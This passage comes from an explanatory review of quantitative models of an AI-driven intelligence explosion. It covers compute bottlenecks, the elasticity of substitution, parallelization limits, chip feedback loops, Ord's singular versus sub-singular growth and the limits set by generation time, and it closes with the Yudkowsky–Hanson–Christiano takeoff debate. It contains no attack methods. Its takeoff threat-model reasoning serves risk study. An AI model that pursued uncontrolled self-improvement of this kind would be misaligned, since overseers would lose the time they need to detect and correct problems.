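The weakest step is the estimate of 60% per doubling. It comes from 15 METR tasks that take people between 4 and 18.5 hours. AI research includes projects that take months, so the method extrapolates far beyond the data. Fitting to all tasks over one hour lowers the estimate to about 30%, while using data on programmers fixing problems in their own open-source projects raises it to about 73%. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. If real research tasks of the same length are harder for AI, it can do a smaller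 share of them than its time horizon suggests.

### How close are the two conditions?

Tadepalli has to estimate six inputs: the growth of efficiency, research staff and time horizons, the share of horizon growth due to software, the spread of task lengths, and σ. The simulations vary all six and check whether both ratios are above 1.

| Condition | Best estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
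|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The best estimates are that doubling cumulative research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed for an explosion, and raises the human cap about elevenfold. Returns to efficiency are lower than returns to capability in 80% of the simulations, so slow efficiency gains are more likely than slow capability gains to prevent an explosion. Only capability improves fast enough in 37% of the simulations, only efficiency does in 7%, and neither does in another 7%.

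The capability result holds under either of two pessimistic assumptions, but not under both. The best estimate of σ is 0.61. Replacing this with fixed proportions lowers capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.35. Returns fall to about the same level if each doubling of the time horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. With both changes, returns are only about 0.5, and human tasks would prevent an explosion.

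A reduction of about 6% would bring efficiency returns down to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth, which differ widely. The estimate based on falling prices for running AI models, which gets half the weight, is about 3.2-fold a year. Two estimates based on training are about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year. The fourth is only 9% a year because it leaves out improvements whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, and these account for most of the gains since 2012. Efficiency returns would be about 1.36 using only the price-based estimate and about 0.1 using only the fourth.

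This disagreement is why the growth of efficiency accounts for so much of the uncertainty. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion. Learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. (The two figures don't add up to 100% because some of the uncertainty depends on how the inputs combine.)

### Why 49% is not a probability

The 49% is the share of simulations that meet both conditions, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the chance of an explosion. The figure depends on how the paper weights the published evidence. For example, the simulations treat every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely, though no measurement supports this. Weighting the four efficiency estimates differently could also noticeably raise or lower the figure, because efficiency returns are so close to 1.

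The data also come from different periods. The staff growth figures mostly start in late 2022, while the price-based estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025 and the training estimates go back to 2012. Dividing one growth rate by another makes most sense when both cover the same years.

Every simulation also assumes that the model is correct. According to a METR (2026) note on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, the effect of better AI on the speed of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the feedback loop. Tadepalli fills this gap with assumptions about how tasks combine. The 45% figure measures how much the efficiency data matter if those assumptions are right, and does not account for the possibility that they are wrong.

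The model omits some factors that would make an explosion more likely. It counts an AI with much better research taste than any person only as a more efficient worker at choosing experiments, whereas AI Futures expects superhuman taste to be a major source of acceleration.

The model also assumes that AI never automates every task, though some experts expect full automation within a few years. If AI could do every task, the human cap would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. By the paper's estimates, removing the cap would raise the share of simulations with an explosion only from 49% to 56%, because insufficient efficiency is the more common obstacle.

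Of the omissions that make an explosion look more likely, the most important is computing power for experiments. The model uses chips only to run AI researchers, not their experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed, each researcher can run fewer tests, and an explosion is less likely than the simulations suggest.

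## Could a shortage of computing power hold progress back?

AI companies need chips to run AI researchers, carry out experiments, and do the final training runs that produce new models. A company with too few chips for AI researchers can run fewer of them, but better software directly helps by reducing the computing each one needs. If it has too few for experiments, it can't test all of its researchers' ideas. If it has too few for final training runs, it may know how to make a much better model but be unable to train it.

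Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development, and final training runs took 10%. There are no public figures for how much goes to running AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less.

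### A hundred times the labour, the same experiments

Suppose a company's 1,000 researchers run 1,000 experiments a month, the most its chips allow. AI then raises research labour to the equivalent of 100,000 people, but the limit on experiments stays the same. Research gets no faster if every bit of progress takes a fixed amount of labour and a fixed number of experiments, but it could get much faster if careful thought can replace many of the experiments.

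The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well labour can replace experiments. The two are *complements* if σ is below 1 and *substitutes* if σ is above 1. If they carry equal weight, the standard formula is

speed = [½·E^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E and L are experiments and labour as multiples of their starting levels. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of E × L.) With E stuck at 1, research speeds up by these factors:

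| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

If one experiment in twenty used to lead to an improvement, choosing experiments perfectly would make progress at most twenty times as fast with the same computing power. Going faster than that would require experiments that use less computing power or lead to bigger improvements.

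*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, derives the conditions for an explosion at a fully automated company with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must be above 2 when labour and experiments have equal weight. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

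### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If computing and labour are substitutes, a 1% fall in the relative price of computing should lead companies to use over 1% more of it per employee.

Companies did respond that strongly, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. But this version of the model treats a unit of computing as equally useful for research in 2014 and 2024. Training runs grew enormously over the decade, and researchers may learn little about the models of 2024 from an experiment that was large enough to be informative in 2014. The other version therefore counts experiments near the size of the largest training runs, by dividing research computing by training computing. Its estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative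 σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because the price of computing falls in one and rises in the other. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. The price of a unit of computing fell, so the growing share is what one would expect if computing can substitute for labour. But an experiment near the size of the largest runs rose in price faster than wages did, and by that measure the growing share is what one would expect if labour couldn't replace computing.

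One argument for the second version is that allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate so much if size didn't matter. But the data behind that version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if it did. The first version is sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. Although Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results, recalculating that price lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. Both versions use only 27 observations from four companies, so neither is conclusive.

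### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Better software does not relieve the shortage if useful experiments have to keep pace with the company's most capable model. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on a model of given ability, but it also makes the model from the company's final training run more capable. Experiments that keep pace with that model each need twice as much effective computing as before, so the company can run no more of them than it could at the start.

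In comments on the research, Parker Whitfill suggests that a company could get round this by not making its largest models more capable for a while, but says the idea needs more thought. Whitfill also accepts that an explosion can happen even if AI labour and useful experiments are complements, provided that software progress multiplies both and the returns are high enough in both.

Researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed multiple like this raises the maximum speed of progress but doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. To remove that maximum, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, from a thousandth of full size to a millionth and so on.

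Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from history that large experiments can't be essential. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near the largest size, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is decent evidence against the most rigid version of the bottleneck view, but a few leading companies may have kept up their own number of large experiments by taking a growing share of the chips. Growth in research staff could also have hidden some of the effect of having fewer large experiments.

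Forethought also objects to borrowing σ from other industries. Economists' estimates for those industries imply that even unlimited labour would make progress only 2 to 100 times as fast. Forethought finds anything below 10 implausible for AI research, because unlimited superhuman researchers could design far better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. Most of the estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital only roughly doubled, and they measure the effect of adding workers but not of making workers smarter.

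Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, which puts the limit at about 30 times today's speed or higher. It expects the limit to matter little in the early stages. But under the formula, 1,000 times the labour makes research only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83, compared with 32 times if σ is 1. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That range is a judgement, and nobody has measured σ well enough to give a firmer estimate.

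### Software gains that need big training runs

Even if small experiments are informative, the improvements they lead to may not help much on a fixed stock of chips. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more computing it then needed to perform as well.

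Most of the improvements individually cut the computing needed by less than half. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient, though multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments didn't cover still accounts for a gain of less than 100-fold in small models.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from larger scale. The biggest change was the switch from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, to the transformer. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to this switch. Another 3.7-fold gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. These two changes account for about 10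 of the 12 doublings of efficiency that the researchers could explain.

The history of that balance also shows that small experiments can mislead. Chan and colleagues cite two rules for scaling up models, from 2020 and 2022, as examples of successful extrapolation from very small runs. But the 2022 rule corrected the 2020 one, whose errors came partly from using models that were too small. Following the 2020 rule did little harm within the range it was tested on, but the harm grew beyond that range.

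Measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers with the same design, each trained with more computing power than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on the 63% growth, because it would stop if training budgets stopped rising.

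Because r depends on measured efficiency growth, the historical estimates may be far too high for a company that can't get more chips. For example, if two-thirds of the measured growth came from larger training runs, an r of 1.5 would fall to 0.5. The true fraction is uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the results for 2023 are extrapolations, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

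Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing without more computing.

They also give a good reason to doubt that progress would stop so completely. Companies kept building larger models, which may be why researchers found methods that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, or a company told its AI researchers to improve themselves with a fixed number of chips, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such methods there are.

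### How many researchers can work at once?

Extra researchers might not help much even with plenty of chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps can't start until others finish.

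Jones's equation doesn't limit how many researchers can work productively at once, so Trammell adds a limit, assuming that existing tools impose one. If the limit were 50,000, a company with 20 million AI researchers would make progress no faster than it would with 50,000, and doubling the 20 million wouldn't speed it up.

AI research has at least two limits of this kind. First, training runs and experiments contain calculations that depend on earlier ones, so more chips can run more experiments at once but can't shorten each one. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share all their records. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed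 faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins.

Full automation could therefore bring a large one-off jump in speed, after which progress depends on how fast the limit rises. Tools such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, which Trammell calls *parallelization technology*, can raise the limit. If this technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual analysis based on r still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

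In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs, but no longer enough. Trammell thinks automation will probably lead to a technological explosion anyway. Almost no one has studied how fast the limit rises. Researchers could look for the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as finding a way to train a small language model with less compute, and checking when adding more agents stops helping within a fixed time. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far those tools raise the limit.

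### Getting more and better chips

AI might also relieve the shortage of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops: AI can write better software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chips. The table gives the paper's estimates of how likely progress is to accelerate when each loop is added to the ones above it.

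| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and code | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and make enough chips | About 75% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build new factories | About 90% |

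The chances rise because hardware seems to offer better returns than software. In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research led to about five doublings in computing per dollar. Some of those inputs were equipment, so doubling only the thinking would achieve less, but it could still produce well over one doubling. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if they also improve the design of robots, output more than doubles.

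If r turns out to be 0.8 with a fixed stock of chips, progress could still accelerate later, though the process would be slower and more people would foresee it. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates it takes about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A company could equip a single large training run sooner by giving it a bigger share of the new chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software research first because it is entirely digital and AI companies have records of their own work. Chip design relies more on knowledge that experts pass on in person, and chip production needs advanced robots, which have progressed relatively slowly.

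Their percentages are judgements based on limited data, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Cunningham and colleagues report that one such obstacle, local opposition, led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### When linked loops accelerate together

Separate loops can accelerate together even if each is too weak to accelerate alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and hardware progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Neither loop reaches the 1% it needs to accelerate alone. But if software and hardware both improve by 1%, each progresses 1.1% faster, which is enough for percentage growth to rise.

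Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derived the general condition, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. It uses a matrix, a grid of numbers measuring how strongly each technology speeds up progress in itself and in every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. In the example with software and hardware, it is 1.1, but only because each speeds up progress in the other. If AI helped to design chips but better chips did nothing for software research, the eigenvalue would be 0.7, and growth would slow down however much AI helped the chip designers.

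Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the contributions of three channels add up, provided that none is strong enough to cause acceleration alone. For example, software might contribute 0.6, money for training chips and data 0.3, and money for experiments and AI researchers 0.2. The total of 1.1 would be enough for acceleration, even though software alone is well below the threshold.

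How much the economic channels contribute is mostly unknown. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years, so the loop through the whole economy has probably been weak so far. A loop through one company's income could be stronger. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending, so the supply of chips depends on what investors expect as well as on what AI earns.

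The same money can buy training data, which might run short even if chips don't. Cunningham and colleagues cite one view that most algorithmic progress has come from better data, and an opposing view that it has mostly let models learn more from the data they have. Filtering web text seems to give only a one-off gain, but companies may be able to keep producing new exercises for models to practise on, partly with AI's help. They would still need chips, since generating and checking millions of attempts takes computing power.

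## How sharp could the acceleration become?

In the growth equation dA/dt = k·Aᵖ, A reaches infinity on a particular date if p is greater than 1. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. People who use the equation mostly think it could describe a large part of an intelligence explosion before it stops fitting. Ord shows that the infinity comes from assuming that the speed of progress depends on a power of A and that every improvement feeds back instantly.

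Each time A doubles, its percentage growth rate rises by a factor of 2ᵖ⁻¹, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. If the power p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and an infinite series of doublings taking 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on finishes within 24 months. If p is 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and the infinite series takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling.

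In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec tried exponents closer and closer to 1. With the same initial growth rate, reaching infinity takes ten times as long at an exponent of 1.1 as at 2, and a hundred times as long at 1.01, but growth still reaches infinity in a finite time.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Now replace the power with a logarithm:

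dA/dt = k·A·log A

The percentage growth rate is k·log A, which rises by a fixed amount with each doubling. A still eventually grows faster than any exponential, but each doubling time is shorter than the last by a smaller percentage. The table compares this equation with a power law (p = 1.77) that has the same first two doubling times.

| Doubling | Power law | A log A |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
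| 2nd | 7 months | 7 months |
| 3rd | 4.1 months | 5 months |
| 4th | 2.4 months | 3.9 months |
| 10th | 3 days | 1.7 months |
| All of them | 29 months | No finite time |

In the A log A column, A squares every year. If it starts at 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then over 4 billion, but it is finite on every date. Ord calls growth *singular* if it reaches infinity in finite time. Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time is *sub-singular*.

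A general test separates the two. Write dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed of progress at level A. One more unit of A then takes about 1/f(A) of time, just as a mile takes less time at higher speed. Adding up these times over all levels above the starting level A₀ gives the date of infinity:

t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If A grows at rate f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity, provided f(A) stays above zero so that progress doesn't stop on the way. Growth is singular if this time is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, it is one unit of time. For f(A) = A log A, the integral grows without limit, so A stays finite at all times. Moravec found that the boundary between these cases is thin, since squaring the logarithm, to give f(A) = A(log A)², is enough to make growth singular again.

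Ord reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the A log A equation because it is hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil therefore expects growth rates that stay finite but look almost vertical to ordinary people.

A log A could arise naturally, for example if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of the total because researchers learn a little from each other. Ord still thinks the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow in smooth models like this, since a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth out of it. That may matter little in practice, because with A⁰·⁹⁹·log A, the percentage growth rate starts to fall only after A passes about 10⁴³.

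### When feedback comes in steps

In a differential equation, each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. AI development proceeds in larger steps, as a company trains a model, uses it for research, and trains another model using the results. The *generation time* is the length of one such cycle. Ord compares the cycle to feedback between a microphone and its own loudspeaker, where the sound also grows in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. A smooth curve describes that growth well enough, but the steps are harder to ignore when each one lasts months.

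Suppose each generation takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. If A instead grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it becomes infinite after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The average doubling time in the stepwise version falls from 12 months in the first year to about one month in the fifth, and keeps falling towards zero. But A is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of generations have passed and each has added a finite amount.

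To reach infinity, then, generations have to get shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, so that infinitely many generations fit before some date.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows past every limit.

Whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how alarming it would be, because greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each one multiplies A by 2ᴬ. The total time grows without limit, so this growth is never singular, but A goes from 1 to a number with over 600 digits in just over two years. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, with A reaching infinity after about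 a century, but A rises by only about 2 in the first two years.

If generation time has any minimum, even one second, singular growth is impossible, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Ord thinks some minimum is very likely, and so regards sub-singular growth as the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth.

### Solomonoff's four years

The idea of a loop that shortens itself goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he considered what would happen if AI systems did the research that improves computers. The systems would run on the computers they were improving, so each improvement would speed them up.

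In Ord's simplified version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after that, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed is infinite after four years. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because somebody has to build and install the new machines:

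| Doubling | Time without a minimum | Total so far | Time with a three-month minimum | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 | 24 months | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 months | 36 | 12 months | 36 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 | 6 months | 42 |
| 4th | 3 months | 45 | 3 months | 45 |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 46.5 | 3 months | 48 |
| 6th | 3 weeks | 47.3 | 3 months | 51 |

After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold gain each year. The acceleration has ended, but the growth rate is eight times what it was at the start.

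The minimum leads to exponential growth here only because each generation doubles speed. If each generation added a fixed number of points instead, growth would end up linear. If each multiplied speed by a larger factor than the last, growth would keep accelerating but never reach a singularity.

Solomonoff's own equations assume that computing costs halve every four years at the start and that the AI workforce grows as people spend money on it. If a year's budget would buy, at the initial prices, machines equal to the whole community of human computer scientists, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that budget, they take 21.5 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail as they get near it, but expected growth of at least a hundredfold in an intermediate case where they reach infinity after 11 years.

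*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) addressed this problem before the 2003 note. It starts with a fixed number of people who add to knowledge at a steady pace, which makes computers exponentially faster. It then has the computers do the research, at a rate proportional to their speed. According to Ord, Moravec went on to show that the speed-up needn't be exponential for infinitely many generations of machines to fit into a finite time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, it takes 1/n² as long, and all the generations together take about 1.6 times as long as the first. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

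### Can training runs get short enough?

The obvious minimum time for each round of AI software improvement is the length of a training run, which was about three months for a leading model in early 2025. If runs stay that long and each makes the model's software twice as efficient, the gain is 16-fold a year. In their study of the software and chip loops, Davidson and colleagues assumed that algorithms had recently brought a roughly threefold gain each year, or tenfold with extra computing power included. A 16-fold gain is much faster than the first figure but only a little faster than the second. With three-month runs, a really sharp explosion would therefore require each new model to be far more than twice as good as the last.

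Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining would slow acceleration but not prevent it, because a company can choose to shorten its training runs. If an algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model, the company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of training a better one. The paper's best guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds one more doubling, which the company uses to shorten its runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

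Retraining causes a longer delay if automation comes suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought's spreadsheet model starts with 100-day runs and software progress about ten times as fast as today's. In the model, capabilities go to infinity after about 5 months if improvements take effect at once, and after 16 months with retraining. If runs have already shortened to 30 days, it takes 10 months with retraining. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless runs get shorter beforehand or large gains come without retraining.

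This answers the claim that training runs would prevent acceleration. It doesn't overcome Ord's theorem, because retraining is continuous in the spreadsheet and so there is no shortest loop. In practice, shortening a training run from 100 days to one would use up a hundredfold gain in efficiency, or almost seven doublings, none of which would make the model smarter. Forethought also assumes that a company can split the training work across enough chips, and says that retraining could slow an explosion much more if it can't.

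A company can also improve a model between training runs by fine-tuning it on extra examples, giving it better instructions, or improving its *scaffold*, the software that supplies its tools and manages its work. Some of these changes take less than a day to make and test. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected improvements of this kind help as much as multiplying the computing used in training by 5 to 30, which is between two and five doublings.

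Ord accepts that such loops can be very fast, down to seconds for a model that redesigns its own scaffold. But better scaffolds can probably improve a fixed model only up to a limit, after which further progress depends on the slower loops again. Developing a replacement for the machines that print today's most advanced chips, for example, could take decades. The fast loops would most likely produce a burst of improvement after each training run, which would make progress uneven and could still make it much faster. Nobody has shown that the fast loops could sustain an explosion without new training runs.

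### A spurt in part of the system

Acceleration can also stop because AI is better at improving some parts of its own software than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where training needs two processes and AI can speed up only the first. Suppose each process initially uses 50 units of computing, and AI repeatedly halves the amount the first one needs, faster each time. The total falls from 100 units to 75, 62.5, 56.3 and then 53.1. Overall efficiency rises by 33%, 20%, 11% and then 6%, and it can never more than double, because the second process still uses 50 units.

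Cunningham and colleagues call this a *growth spurt*. Amdahl's law again sets the limit, but the spurt could be as large as tenfold if the process that AI can improve accounts for 90% of the cost. While it lasts, the spurt may even meet their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which applies to a given moment and doesn't guarantee that the acceleration will continue. The spurt can resume if AI learns to improve the other process.

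A low ceiling has the same effect. For example, if *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip, already use 50% of the chip's capacity, better kernels can yield at most a twofold gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results cheaply, such as making models run faster, and least with new model designs, which are expensive to test. To interpret a sudden acceleration, it therefore helps to know which parts of the software are improving.

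The acceleration might also be confined to certain abilities. The feedback loop depends on *narrow* capabilities, the ones that help AI find better algorithms, and not on the *broad* capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Suppose the loop has a combined strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% rise in efficiency makes the next one 0.3% less useful for broad capabilities. Broad capabilities would accelerate only if 1.2 − 0.3 were greater than 1. It is 0.9, so their percentage growth would slow even as AI got better at improving algorithms ever faster.

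This could happen if other kinds of work need data that AI companies lack. But Cunningham and colleagues admit that the division is a simplification. A "narrow" acceleration might include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are also easy to check, and some of the progress could carry over to other work.

Ord described a related delay in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026). An AI that became extraordinarily intelligent inside a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but couldn't yet run a large company. Ord guesses that reaching senior-level performance might take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

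### Where the ceiling is, and whether it matters

Even an explosion that isn't narrow must eventually stop. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before it reaches physical limits. They assume that the first AI to match top human experts takes about 100,000 times as much computing to train as a human brain uses to learn, and guess that algorithms could then improve on the brain by another factor of ten million, though this second number is very uncertain. They estimate that a trillionfold gain would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

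A trillionfold gain is 40 doublings. How long these would take depends heavily on the shortest possible loop, as a toy model by Eth and Davidson helps to show. In their model the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the last, so infinity comes at eight months. The table adds a minimum doubling time to their figures:

| Shortest possible doubling | Time to complete 40 doublings |
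|---|---|
| No minimum | 8 months |
| One day | 9 months |
| One week | 15 months |
| One month | 42 months |

With no minimum generation time, software reaches the ceiling less than four minutes before the date of infinity, so the ceiling has almost no effect on timing. With a minimum of a month, acceleration ends after three doublings, when software is only eight times as efficient as at the start, and the other 37 doublings follow at a steady pace. On these numbers, generation time limits how sharp the explosion becomes long before software reaches the physical ceiling.

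Progress could also stall well below the physical limits. Ord lists several possible reasons, including the limits of neural networks, a lack of training data for some skills, and flaws in the AI that starts the process. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that a rapid software explosion would slow after a thousandfold gain, and that further acceleration would have to wait for AI to improve the design and production of chips. Explosions that begin differently might end at quite different levels.

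A ceiling would be hard to detect in advance. A standard model is dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K), where K is the highest level A can reach. When A is at 1% of K, it grows 99% as fast as it would with no ceiling, even though it can double fewer than seven more times.

Ord finds it plausible that these limits would divide an explosion into phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research, and then accelerate as automation shortens the loop. It would become exponential again at the much faster pace of machines, and finally level off.

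### What still matters if nothing becomes infinite

AI progress could still be dangerous without a singularity. In Ord's simplest example, AI research runs ten times as fast as it would with people alone, with no further acceleration, so society gets a decade of progress every year. A company six months ahead of its rival would have a lead worth five years of work at the old pace. Each new model could also be so much better than the last that nobody would have time to learn from the problems of the models in between. Ord told Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't lead to an intelligence explosion, but he considers one a credible possibility and thinks even a temporary speed-up would be dangerous.

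Rising growth rates also don't show that a singularity is coming. For example, if a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30% and so on, it would never become infinite, but after a year it would be about 310 times its starting level. The size of that increase is surely more useful to know than whether the growth leads to a singularity.

People who disagree about whether to use a measure or its logarithm should still agree on whether growth is singular, because taking the logarithm can't make an infinite quantity finite. This is an advantage of the singularity condition over the condition for faster-than-exponential growth, since taking the logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth.

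No measurement over a limited period can settle that. The integral runs over every level of A up to infinity, and faster growth at one level can make up for slow growth at another. In the comparison of the power law with A log A, the first two doublings were identical. An estimate of p above 1 is evidence that progress is accelerating now, but only weak evidence of how far the acceleration will go, especially when it is close to the threshold, as most estimates for AI research are.

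Generation time is easier to observe. Companies know how long their training runs take and how soon a new model starts contributing to the next one. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report these times, both for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. Quickly falling times would give outsiders some warning of faster progress. If the times stopped falling, there would be reason to expect the growth rate to level off, unless each generation brought larger gains than the last.

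## How long would it take to get from one threshold to the next?

Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump once an AI system can improve itself. In his view, AI does little for its own development before that point, and afterwards it might far surpass people within weeks or even hours. Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, expects many projects to make modest advances and trade them with one another, so that no single system gets far ahead of the rest. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with both in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano expects growth to accelerate continuously until it is extremely fast, because before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it.

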